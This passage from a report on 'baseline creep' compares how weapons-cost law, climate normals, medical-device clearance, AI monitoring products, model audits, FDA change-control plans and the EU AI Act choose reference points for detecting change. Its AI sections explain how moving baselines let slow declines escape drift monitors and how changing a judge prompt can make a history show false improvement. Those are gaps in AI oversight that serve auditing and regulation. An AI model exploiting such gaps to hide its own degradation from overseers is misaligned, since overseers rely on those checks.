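It is much less clear that the rule kept costs down. GAO told Congress in 2011 that the new test had increased the number of reported breaches in 2005 and 2006. The number later fell. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of about 5.7 breaches a year for the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year for the ten years from 2012. But few analysts credit the Act for the lower cost growth of recent years. The earlier Congressional Research Service history lists other possible reasons for the fall in breaches, including tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and the cancellation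 of troubled ones.

Breaches rarely end a programme. DOD recorded 20 critical breaches between 2009 and 2015, but by May 2016 it had terminated two programmes after critical breaches under the 2009 law. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System had a breach in 2009 and another in 2015. The fact sheet *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* concludes that the mechanism "isn't working". That may be fair if the purpose is to control costs, but the Act began as a reporting requirement, and the second test did improve reporting.

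A fixed baseline also doesn't stop managers from changing what they measure. The manager of the AH-1Z attack helicopter programme reportedly said the programme had cut its planned purchase from 105 to 58 aircraft to avoid a critical breach. GAO (2005) questioned DOD's policy of leaving out the effects of smaller orders and added capabilities when calculating breaches.

Such adjustments can correct a misleading figure. When DOD cut its order for one type of bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme still had a significant breach because DOD had to spread the fixed development costs over fewer bombs. Adjustments can also hide a real increase, so Congress needs both the adjusted and unadjusted figures to tell which has happened.

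Averages can hide rising costs, just as they can hide an AI system's decline for one group of users. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers were 22.9% and 24.0% above their 2008 estimates, but the programme as a whole had no breach.

The scope of the law can also change. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the defence authorisation act of December 2025 raised the dollar thresholds that define a major programme. Fewer programmes will therefore have to meet the stricter requirements.

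Each approved cost estimate for a weapon becomes the reference for the next, as each approved version of an AI system does. But costs are easier to compare over time than AI behaviour. DOD can adjust a 20-year-old estimate for inflation and compare it with today's. An AI developer needs the old test cases and scoring method to still work, and has to track many kinds of behaviour, each measured with some sampling error.

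### Federal IT projects

US government software projects often change their baselines. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) defines a project's baseline as its goals for cost, schedule and performance. GAO surveyed the managers of 180 projects, randomly sampled from the 778 major IT projects at 24 agencies, to find out how often these goals changed.

About 48% of the projects had a new baseline. GAO found that 51% of these had changed baseline at least twice and about 11% at least four times. That means about a quarter of all major projects were on at least their third baseline, and about one in twenty on at least their fifth. Given the sample size, the 48% is probably accurate to within 6 or 7 percentage points.

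The managers' reasons included changes in a project's goals, changes in funding and mistakes in the original estimate. GAO accepts that such reasons can be valid, but warns that agencies can also use a new baseline to mask delays and overspending. According to eWeek, Senator Tom Carper said some agencies were re-baselining to cover overruns or to keep delays from Congress.

The count can't show how often that happened. One project might have four new baselines because Congress expanded it four times, while another might have one new baseline that hides a doubling of its cost. To measure creep, GAO would also have needed to know how far each project had moved from its first plan.

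According to eWeek, Congress had already required agencies since 1994 to keep major IT purchases within 90% of their original plans. The White House budget office was supposed to report on this every year, but it produced only three reports in 14 years. The original plans therefore remained the legal standard, but Congress rarely received a report comparing purchases with them.

GAO also found that all the major agencies had re-baselining policies, but none was fully consistent with best practices, which include describing how to develop a new baseline. GAO recommended more comprehensive policies, but it surveyed agencies before they adopted such policies, so the survey can't show whether they would work.

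These projects resemble AI more closely than fighter aircraft do in one respect, because the goals of software often change while people are building it. However, GAO counted changes to project plans, not changes in how the finished software behaved, so the 48% figure cannot be used to estimate how often AI developers reset a behavioural baseline or how much those resets hide.

### Climate normals

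The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) keeps a moving baseline and a fixed one for different purposes. When meteorologists call a day or a year "warmer than normal", they are comparing it with a *climate normal*, an average over 30 years. These 30-year periods previously did not overlap, so the 1961–1990 normal was due to remain the standard until the 1991–2020 normal was ready.

In 2015 the WMO decided to update the normal every ten years instead. WMO (2021) lists the first periods under the new definition as 1981–2010 and 1991–2020. The same decision made 1961–1990 a fixed reference period for assessing long-term climate change.

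WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* explains why both an updated baseline and a fixed one are necessary. Power companies that forecast peak demand and farmers who choose crops need to know what weather to expect now, and an average centred on 1975 would mislead them. Researchers who measure warming need a reference that stays fixed as temperatures rise.

Suppose the temperature rises steadily by 0.02°C a year, and a weather service switches from the 1981–2010 normal to the 1991–2020 normal at the start of 2021.

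| Year | Above the normal then in use | Above 1961–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.49°C | 0.89°C |
| 2021 | 0.31°C | 0.91°C |

The fixed column shows that the second year is warmer. That year looks closer to normal in the first column because the normal has risen by 0.2°C, so anyone who saw only that column might think the climate had cooled.

Some questions call for a different baseline from the fixed period. The Paris Agreement's temperature targets refer to pre-industrial conditions, for which the WMO uses 1850–1900. The year 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than that period. Two researchers quoted by Stockholm University expected the new normals to make climate change harder to explain, because people might measure the 1.5-degree goal from the wrong period.

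PreventionWeb reports that the WMO's proposal kept 1961–1990 as the fixed reference until there was "a compelling scientific case for changing it". Anyone who wants to move that baseline therefore has to justify the change, while the operational normal changes on schedule without any justification.

The climate case is a good model for monitoring an AI system's inputs, which can change without anyone's approval. A lender could likewise keep both a recent and an original reference for its applicants. The climate case is a weaker model for monitoring updates to the system, which someone has to accept or reject. The WMO makes no such decision about a warm year, so its fixed reference is never grounds for rejecting one.

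The remedy is arithmetically sound, since moving the normal does not change the 1961–1990 average. It may not prevent misunderstanding, however, and the researchers' warning suggests that a weather service should state the reference period with every figure.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

In the United States, a manufacturer can often bring a medical device to market through *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already on the market, rather than showing in a clinical trial that it is safe and effective. The predicate may have entered the market in the same way, and so may its own predicate, back to devices sold before the modern rules began in 1976.

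Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such ancestry in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant was DePuy's ASR, which the company had recalled. Its ancestry included 95 different devices.

That number doesn't give the length of the chain, because a device can have several predicates. If every device had two and none appeared twice, six generations would produce more than 95 ancestors. Manufacturers can also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. A new hip implant might take its cup from one predicate and its metal surface from another, so each part has a precedent even though nobody has tested the combination.

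Redberg told UCSF (2013) that some of the original devices in these chains had since been recalled or withdrawn, but that later devices could still rely on their approval. A chain of predicates can therefore continue after one of its earlier devices has proved unsafe, whereas each new drug in a chain of trials must at least pass a test against its comparator.

*Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 US patients had received metal-on-metal hips, which failed more often than hips made of other materials. Nearly half of the implants of one type failed within six years.

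Ardaugh and colleagues blame the clearance process for allowing a device that nobody had shown to be safe and effective. The device's ancestry supports that criticism, but it doesn't show that the ASR got worse through a series of small changes. A single faulty design choice could have caused the failures. The ASR, like the shuttle accidents, was also chosen as a case because it went wrong, so it can't show how often long chains of predicates lead to unsafe devices.

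AI medical software can also reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, although regulators have separate rules for some later updates. Outside medicine, a developer who combines a language model, a search tool and a filter that have each been accepted might similarly argue that the product needs little further testing, but the parts could still fail together.

In a passage that RAPS quotes, Ardaugh and colleagues say that the ASR's high rate of repeat operations became evident after nine months, when the Australian joint registry compared the device with all other conventional total hip replacements. The registry didn't depend on the chain of predicates, because it compared the new hip directly with what patients would otherwise have received. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have found the same problem. A trial could have found it before the device went on general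 sale, whereas a registry can find a fault only after patients have received the implant.

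## Monitoring practice in deployed AI systems

Companies that run AI systems seldom publish records of their re-baselining, whereas public bodies usually leave a record when they re-baseline weapons programmes or weather normals. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' baselines therefore comes from a few papers by operators and from the manuals of monitoring products.

### A retailer's monitor

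*MOSS* gives one of the fullest accounts. It describes a monitor, built by developers at the US retailer Target, that has run for more than six months on product recommendations, search results and special offers. Every four hours the monitor samples products, favouring those with the most traffic, and uses OpenAI's o3 language model to score how well each recommended item fits, from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or less alerts human reviewers.

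After each run, the monitor adds a record to a history file for each *strategy* (a kind of recommendation, such as substitutes for a product or items that go with it). The record includes the mean score and the *alert rate*, the share of pairs that scored 3 or less. Two drift checks use this history, and either measure alone can trigger them.

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
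| Sudden change | This run with the last 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5, or up 25 |
| Slow change | The last 7 days with the last 30 | Score down 1.0 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Down 2.0, or up 20 |

A sudden 2-point rise in the mean score also triggers an alert, because the developers think such a jump in a stable system is more likely to come from a data fault than from a real improvement.

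The monitor has helped to find two defects. A faulty calculation spoiled the recommendations for rarely viewed products in a few categories, and software that filled gaps in product bundles added unsuitable items, such as an adult horror paperback beside a children's board book. In an offline test on 99 products, a new set of algorithms cut the alert rate from 41.6% to 9.8%. Reviewers who examined 116 alerts from an earlier version of the scoring prompt found 98 worth acting on. The deployed prompt did worse on a human-labelled benchmark, where it found 58% of the bad recommendations and 47% of its alerts were false.

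None of these results tests the drift checks. The alerts that revealed both defects were about individual items. The developers describe the drift thresholds as heuristics and leave detection delays and false alarms to future work.

A baseline made from a monitor's own history also can't reveal a fault that was there when the history began. If the bundles had a 41.6% alert rate from the first day, both drift checks would have treated that rate as normal. The repair might then have set off an alarm, because it raised the mean score in the offline test from 4.68 to 6.93, more than the 2-point change that counts as suspicious.

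### What the 30-day reference misses

Both of the monitor's windows end at the present. If every run scores the same number of pairs, the seven-day mean is centred 3.5 days ago and the 30-day mean 15 days ago, so their centres are 11.5 days apart. (The monitor weights runs by the number of pairs, so uneven runs would shift these centres slightly.) As with any sliding windows, a steady fall of $r$ points a day produces a gap that levels off at $11.5r$. The gap reaches 1.0 point only if

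$$r \geq \frac{1.0}{11.5} \approx 0.087 \text{ points a day}$$

That is about 2.6 points a month, on a scale where the highest and lowest scores are only nine points apart. The score check will miss any steady decline slower than this.

The alert-rate check would probably trigger first. In one production run, substitutes had a mean score of 6.54 and an alert rate of 13.0%, while bundles had a mean score of 4.88 and an alert rate of 38.5%. Each one-point drop in mean score therefore corresponded to a rise of about 15 percentage points in the alert rate, and the bundle repair gives a similar figure of 14. At that ratio, a 10-point rise in the alert rate corresponds to a fall of about 0.7 points in the score, and the check would detect declines of more than about 0.06 points a day. But this ratio comes from comparing kinds of recommendation, and it might not hold for a decline over time. For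 example, if all the excellent matches became only good, the mean score would fall but the alert rate would not rise.

Suppose the score for related items falls by 0.04 points a day. The score gap levels off at 0.46 points and the alert-rate gap at about 7 percentage points, so the slow check never triggers a warning. The sudden check compares each run with a week centred 3.5 days earlier and measures a fall of only 0.14 points. After 60 days, the mean score has fallen from 5.26 to 2.86, and the alert rate has risen from a third to roughly two-thirds.

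People might notice anyway, since reviewers would be getting twice as many alerts. But they could respond by lowering the alert threshold to make the queue manageable, which would hide the problem. The developers had already changed the scoring prompt, partly to reduce alerts to a number reviewers could handle. With the new prompt, the judge found 32% of the bad substitute recommendations, down from 63%, although the benchmark had only about 20 of them. A history that spans such a change could show an improvement that never happened. *MOSS* lists the judge's identity among the stored fields, but not the prompt version.

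The developers intend the drift checks to complement regular rescoring of a fixed calibration set. This set works like anchor items, so rescoring it can reveal only a change in the judge. Detecting a slow decline in the recommendations would require an older reference, which the team already has because the history file records every run. Comparing the latest week with the first would take almost no effort, but *MOSS* describes no such check.

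### Fixed and moving references in e-commerce

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of reference in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, but on different data. They used a moving reference on artificial streams with three changes each, comparing every block of 5,000 observations with the previous 5,000. In three of the four families of streams for which they plot results, the best test gave a clear signal around every change but not in between, as expected with a moving reference once both blocks contain only new data.

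Pullu and colleagues used a fixed reference on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The table has no record of outcomes, so they gave each row an artificial label and then changed the rule for assigning labels partway through. They divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with the same 100,000 reference rows. At full strength, the larger of their two changes altered about 26% of the labels in a block.

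With this reference, the measured distance jumped and stayed high after a sudden change, while it climbed steadily during a slow one. The best test flagged 95% of the changed blocks after the sudden change and 71% after the slow ones, with false alarms on about 3% of unchanged blocks. It flagged no changed blocks when the change affected only 1.4% of labels.

The slow changes give some idea of how a moving reference would have done on the same table. The average strength that Pullu and colleagues report implies that the transition lasted seven or eight blocks. If it was steady, neighbouring blocks differed by only 3 or 4% of labels. The test missed six blocks, and if those were the earliest, it needed a change of more than about 15% to raise an alarm. Under these assumptions, comparing each block with the one before would have missed the whole transition. This is only an estimate, because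 Pullu and colleagues didn't run that comparison and ran each scenario only once.

Their study also shows a problem that can arise with fixed references. A test that examined each column separately raised an alarm on every block, including those before the change. Pullu and colleagues trace this to columns of identification numbers, which differed between the reference rows and the blocks partly because the two samples were drawn from the table in different ways. A permanent alarm like this would give operators a good reason to replace the baseline, but sampling the reference and current data in the same way would be a better fix.

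### What monitoring products offer

Amazon's SageMaker lets users decide what happens to the baseline when they retrain a model. According to AWS's *Baseline calculation, drift detection and lifecycle with ClarifyCheck and QualityCheck steps*, each retraining run that includes these checks calculates a new baseline. Users then choose, through two settings, whether the software checks the new version against the old baseline and which baseline it uses for later versions.

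| Check against old baseline? | Baseline kept for later | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Old | Every version faces the same baseline |
| Yes | New | Each version faces only the baseline of the one before |
| No | Old | This version escapes the check, but later ones don't |
| No | New | The new version sets its own standard |

Baseline creep can build up under the arrangement in the second row, which is the same as the Reset policy that Feng and colleagues simulated. A hospital that retrained its model every quarter, as in their tests, and refreshed the baseline each time would use about 40 baselines in a decade.

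AWS suggests the third row when a drift alarm prompted the retraining. This is sensible because data that set off an alarm would probably fail the same check again, and the old baseline remains in place for the next version. The settings apply separately to five types of check, including data quality and model bias, so a lender could keep its original baseline for bias while updating the one for applicants' ages.

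AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends basing performance baselines on the first representative period in production, and notes that these may differ from the release criteria. Suppose a company requires 90% accuracy for release and the system then achieves 87% in production. If the baseline is set at 87%, the monitor will raise no alert while accuracy stays there, even though it is below the release requirement. The guidance also mentions training or validation data as a baseline, so a team following it could use either kind.

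Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* supports fixed and rolling references, and recommends training data as the baseline for changes in inputs and validation data for changes in predictions. However, the default configuration uses recent production data, according to Microsoft's set-up instructions. Microsoft's older monitoring tool usually used the training data, according to the company's migration notes. A customer who migrates and accepts the default may therefore switch from a fixed baseline to a recent one without deciding to re-baseline.

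Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, creates a default baseline for every model from production data covering the 12 months before the user registers the model and the three months after. Any drift in those three months becomes part of the baseline. The software also recalculates the baseline if new records arrive with dates in the baseline period, which can change drift figures it has already reported. Users who want a fixed baseline can upload a dataset instead.

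According to Fiddler's programming manual, users can't edit the settings of an existing baseline. They have to create another one and point their monitors to it. This restriction is useful because the old baseline remains available for comparison unless someone deletes it. Fiddler also lets customers keep several baselines for one model, so they can monitor against both an original and a recent reference. In its guide to baseline types, Fiddler recommends static baselines for compliance and audits.

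Companies disagree about whether training data make a good baseline. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running models, compares live inputs with the training data, and live predictions with the model's predictions on data held back from training. Evidently AI, which makes monitoring tools, generally advises against training data in its course and lists validation data and earlier production batches as alternatives. Developers often clean or rebalance training data, so live data may differ from them on the first day of deployment. Earlier production batches are safe to use only if someone has checked that the system was working well at the time. The course also describes a "static" reference that the team updates once a month, which in this report's terms is a fixed reference with 12 resets a year.

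### What operators don't report

The manuals describe the options available to customers, but none of these companies says how many customers keep the default, how often they replace a baseline, or whether anyone has to approve the change. *MOSS* describes drift checks with no approval step, because both baselines shift automatically with the date. It also doesn't report how far the latest scores are from the first ones.

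A survey of AI operators, like the one US auditors made of federal IT projects, would need to collect the date of each reset, the reason for it, who approved it and the difference between the old and new baselines. Much of this information may already exist in software logs. Without it, nobody can say whether baseline creep is common or rare in deployed systems.

### Audits of models that someone else controls

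An operator that rents a language model may lose its original baseline without choosing to replace it. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes a September 2025 audit of four rented models. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while the pitch stayed the same and the founder's name and university varied. When the audit was due to be repeated a year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used in the first audit.

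The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, still ran under the same name and received identical prompts. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others, and in 2026 the difference was about €13,000. An apparent preference for founders with French names had disappeared. As a group, the nine effects that the audit measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was statistically significant after accounting for multiple tests and differences between individual names. The first audit didn't record which model had answered, so the cause of the change is unknown.

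The retired models' successors still favoured elite universities, sometimes in a different way. Among founders who received money, the gap between those from elite universities and the rest fell from about €30,000 with the old DeepSeek model to €9,000 with the new one. But the gap in the share of founders who received anything grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. As in the ride-sharing case, a company that monitored only one measure, here the amounts, would have recorded an improvement.

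Old and new models can be compared directly only while both still run. The study tested both of OpenAI's models on the same day. For the other three pairs, the two measurements were a year apart, so any difference could be due to the new model or to something else that changed in that time.

The time available for such a comparison depends on the provider. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months for the model in the study. Anthropic says it gives 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. No contract the study examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year after it is done.

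Providers sometimes keep a model's name but replace the model behind it. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses include no notice of it. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends using dated versions, recording which model answered each request, and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirect.

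Those records have limits. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew noticeably in five weeks, although its recorded name stayed the same. The study included only one run on each occasion, so its results don't show whether this was a real change or ordinary variation. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the audited version and running it again.

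## What regulators name as the comparison point

Medical device makers have less freedom to choose a baseline than customers of a monitoring product do. In the United States, the FDA names the version that a manufacturer should compare a changed device with, but this version differs between FDA documents, and much of their content is advice rather than law.

### Changes to a cleared device

A federal regulation requires the manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance to apply for a new clearance before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to its intended use. An improvement can also count as a significant effect.

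FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends that manufacturers compare each changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, however many unreviewed changes they have made since. They should apply for a new clearance when the *cumulative* effect of those changes reaches the regulation's threshold. The regulation itself refers to a device that the manufacturer currently sells and is about to change significantly, which someone could read as a comparison with the version now on sale. Under that reading, a long series of small changes might never require a new application.

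FDA sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a manufacturer treats any loss of more than 1 percentage point as significant, and its classifier starts at 92% accuracy and loses 0.4 points with each update. The third update takes it to 90.8%, which is 1.2 points below the cleared version, so the manufacturer has to apply. If FDA clears the new version, later updates are compared with its 90.8% accuracy. The sixth and ninth updates would also require applications, and after ten updates accuracy would be 88%.

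The clearances would therefore reset the baseline three times, but not automatically, because FDA reviews each application and can refuse it. FDA also asks manufacturers to describe changes they made without a new application since the last clearance, if the first application would have covered that kind of detail. This lets a reviewer see more than the latest update.

A manufacturer must apply to FDA if its risk assessment concludes that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if routine testing finds nothing unexpected. If the assessment finds no such risk but testing produces unexpected results, FDA recommends that the manufacturer reconsider. A manufacturer making several changes at once should assess them both separately and together.

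One exception depends on the choice of baseline. A software change that only returns a device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version probably doesn't need a new clearance. If a fault had crept in over several updates, the manufacturer could repair it without applying for a new clearance, although it should still analyse the effect of the repair.

FDA explains in the guidance that "should" means recommended, not required. A manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA still listed the guidance as final in June 2026.

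### From a region of changes to a legal plan

A model that retrains every month could need constant applications under these rules. Most AI devices that FDA had authorised by 2019 avoided this problem because they were "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested that manufacturers could have future changes reviewed in advance. This paper prompted the simulations by Feng and colleagues.

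The manufacturer would describe a "region of potential changes" around the specifications of the original device, along with a protocol for making those changes safely. FDA would then treat later changes in one of three ways:

- If a change stayed within the region and followed the protocol, the manufacturer would record it without a new application.
- If a change fell outside the agreed limits but kept the same intended use, FDA might carry out a "focused review" of the revised limits.
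- If a change went beyond the authorised intended use, the manufacturer would apply again.

A region fixed around the original device limits how far a system can move in total, as a fixed baseline does. Focused reviews could weaken that limit, because the region itself could creep if reviewers judged each new region against the last one and moved the boundary a little each time.

In the discussion paper, which was not draft guidance, FDA acknowledged that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress provided them in December 2022. Under § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with a *predetermined change control plan* that FDA has authorised. FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. For a device with 510(k) clearance, the changed device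 must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The first condition prevents a manufacturer from selling a poor device on the promise of later improvements. But the law doesn't require a comparison between each update and the original device. It allows FDA to set performance requirements for changes under a plan, without specifying what they should be.

### What a plan contains

According to the National Law Review, FDA published detailed recommendations for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a new edition on 18 August 2025. The summary in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts of a plan as the December edition: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

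In the December edition, FDA asked that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer could test. Retraining on more data of the same type to reduce false alarms could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague. The plan should also state how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. Local versions complicate monitoring because a device used in 50 hospitals could have one original baseline and 50 current ones.

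The methods section covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. For each planned change, the manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when a server has crashed, but it needs careful records because repeated tests give a bad update more chances to pass.

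The impact assessment should compare the device after each change with the device before any changes. It should also describe how the changes affect one another and their cumulative impact. This could reveal that two changes are safe separately but harmful together. However, the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so it is a forecast and can't show how much the device has actually changed after three years of updates.

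### Two comparisons for each update

In the December edition, FDA recommended performance tests that compare each newly modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. Here "original" means the device without any of the planned modifications, but in the 2017 software guidance, "original device" usually means the version in the most recent clearance. A manufacturer whose procedures don't define the term could therefore satisfy a requirement to "compare with the original" in two different ways.

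FDA's recommendation resembles the US law on weapons costs in using both a current and an original baseline. But the law sets a percentage limit for each comparison, while FDA leaves the limits to the individual plan.

FDA's example is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. An update is acceptable if it significantly reduces false alarms and its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the sensitivity and the margin.

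Suppose the original device detects 90% of cases and the margin is 2 points. If the tests are error-free, sensitivity can never fall below 88%, however many updates follow. But a fixed baseline does not protect later gains. If an early update raised sensitivity to 95%, only a limit based on the previous version would stop the next update from lowering it to 88%.

The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace old data so that the tests represent current patients, and whether the method for determining the correct answers has changed. If either the test data or that method changes, the manufacturer would have to rerun the original device instead of relying on its stored score.

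FDA also asks how developers will avoid fitting the device to reused test data, but prescribes no method. It asks about trade-offs between measures, such as a gain in sensitivity that causes an unacceptable loss of specificity, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

### When a plan no longer covers the change

A manufacturer must submit a new application for some changes even if every performance measure stays the same. In another version of the intensive-care example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contained no method for testing predictions, so a new application is required. A drift monitor that tracked only the original measures would not have detected the change.

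A manufacturer will also likely need a new application if it makes a planned change differently from how the plan describes, for instance by skipping a test. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. FDA intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most, which keeps some of the focused review proposed in 2019.

The baseline can be reset when a manufacturer applies for a new feature. The manufacturer should summarise the changes it has already made under the old plan. FDA says it needs to understand the device's current performance, but doesn't intend to review again whether those earlier changes were adequate.

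Suppose the intensive-care software has fallen from 90% to 88% sensitivity under its plan, and the manufacturer applies to add predictions. If FDA authorises the 88% version with a new plan, that version presumably becomes the "original device" for later tests, and another two-point margin would permit a fall to 86%. Each plan would have worked as intended, but the device's sensitivity could end up 4 points below that of the first version FDA reviewed.

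The law provides one check on this. When a device has changed under a plan, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before those changes can serve as a predicate. If the manufacturer uses its own device as the predicate, it must therefore compare the 88% version with the 90% version, not with last month's update, so the application includes the accumulated loss.

But the check applies at the time of review and doesn't preserve the first baseline permanently. According to the December edition, the changed device can become a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later application. The next manufacturer could then compare its product with the 88% version, so the plan doesn't by itself prevent chains of predicates like those researchers found behind a hip implant.

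The drug trials suggest adding a requirement that every later application include the first device's results, and a limit on the total loss. Without that limit, protection depends on whether FDA's reviewers notice the history and consider it important. They may well, since they receive a summary of the changes, but a summary listing 20 updates is not a test of the latest version against the first.

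### Planned and unplanned changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act relies less on comparison with earlier versions. It requires the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

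The main comparison is therefore with a set of requirements. If ten updates lower a hiring tool's accuracy from 92% to 88%, the provider must check whether the tool still complies at 88%, and the answer doesn't depend on how many updates caused the loss. In that respect, an absolute standard resists creep better than a comparison with the previous version. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so a provider that gradually accepts lower accuracy as appropriate could lower the standard even though its wording stays the same.

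The Act's definition refers to a change in the singular and contains no explicit rule for adding up small ones, so a provider could argue that none of the ten updates affected compliance. A regulator could reply that the tenth did, because it took the system below an acceptable level. FDA's software guidance, by contrast, tells manufacturers to count changes together.

Article 43 of the AI Act has an exemption similar to FDA's plans. When a system continues to learn after sale, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The description sets how much the system can change, so a provider who wrote that accuracy might vary between 80% and 95% would have far more room than one who promised to stay within one percentage point of the original accuracy. FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before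 authorising it, but the AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so there may be no outside reviewer to question a generous range.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it continues to comply. The article doesn't require them to compare the system with its original version. A provider could record the system's accuracy every month and check each figure only against the requirements, without calculating the total decline.

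The Act also makes an organisation the provider of another company's high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. The organisation then takes on the duty to assess it. What counts as substantial therefore determines who is responsible as well as whether a new assessment is due.

These high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties to these dates, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Their providers will have a reason to describe updates as minor, and regulators will need records of the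 earlier design to check that description.

### Law, advice and enforcement

The table separates binding rules from recommendations. The entries for change control plans follow the December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance.

| Rule | Status | Comparison | Small changes together | Trigger for a new application or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device regulation | Binding | Names no earlier version | No explicit rule | Possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use |
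| FDA software guidance | Advice | Most recently cleared version | Counted since that clearance | Cumulative effect reaches the regulation's threshold |
| US law on change control plans | Binding | Pre-plan version, when the device serves as a predicate | No explicit rule | A change outside the plan that the ordinary rules cover |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Advice | Original and last modified versions | Assessed in advance for all planned changes | A significant change outside the plan, or one that departs from its methods |
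| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties not yet in effect | The Act's requirements and the changes planned at the initial assessment | No explicit rule in the definition | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |

The clearest instructions about small changes are in the two rows marked "Advice". The US regulation and statute can require a new application, but the instruction to look back past the last update comes from FDA's recommendations. A manufacturer that ignored them would not automatically break the law, but it would need another convincing way to show that its accumulated changes were insignificant.

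FDA considers that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which are legal categories for products that may not be sold. It can respond by seizing devices or seeking a court order. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to follow the limits they agreed to, including any limit on how far a device may change from the original.

FDA's guidance is not evidence of how often the agency uses them against creeping changes. All the example devices in the December edition are hypothetical. To measure enforcement, an outsider would need to know how many updates manufacturers rejected under their own plans, how many they released in breach of those plans, and what FDA did about each breach. The EU's rules on substantial modification of high-risk systems can have no enforcement record until the duties take effect.

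## How frontier AI developers compare a new model with earlier ones

*Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly decide for themselves how to compare a new model with earlier ones, and they record the comparisons in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card* reports on a particular model and is usually published alongside it.

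### Several references in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares the model with its predecessor, with fixed thresholds and with Anthropic's strongest model, which has two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

| Subject | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response to harmful requests | Opus 4.8, the predecessor | Comparable |
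| Cyber capabilities | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Above Opus 4.8, below Mythos 5 |
| Alignment risk | Fable 5 | "Very low", as for Fable 5 |
| Automating AI research | Mythos 5 and a threshold | Comparable with Mythos 5, below the threshold |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5 and a threshold | Below both |

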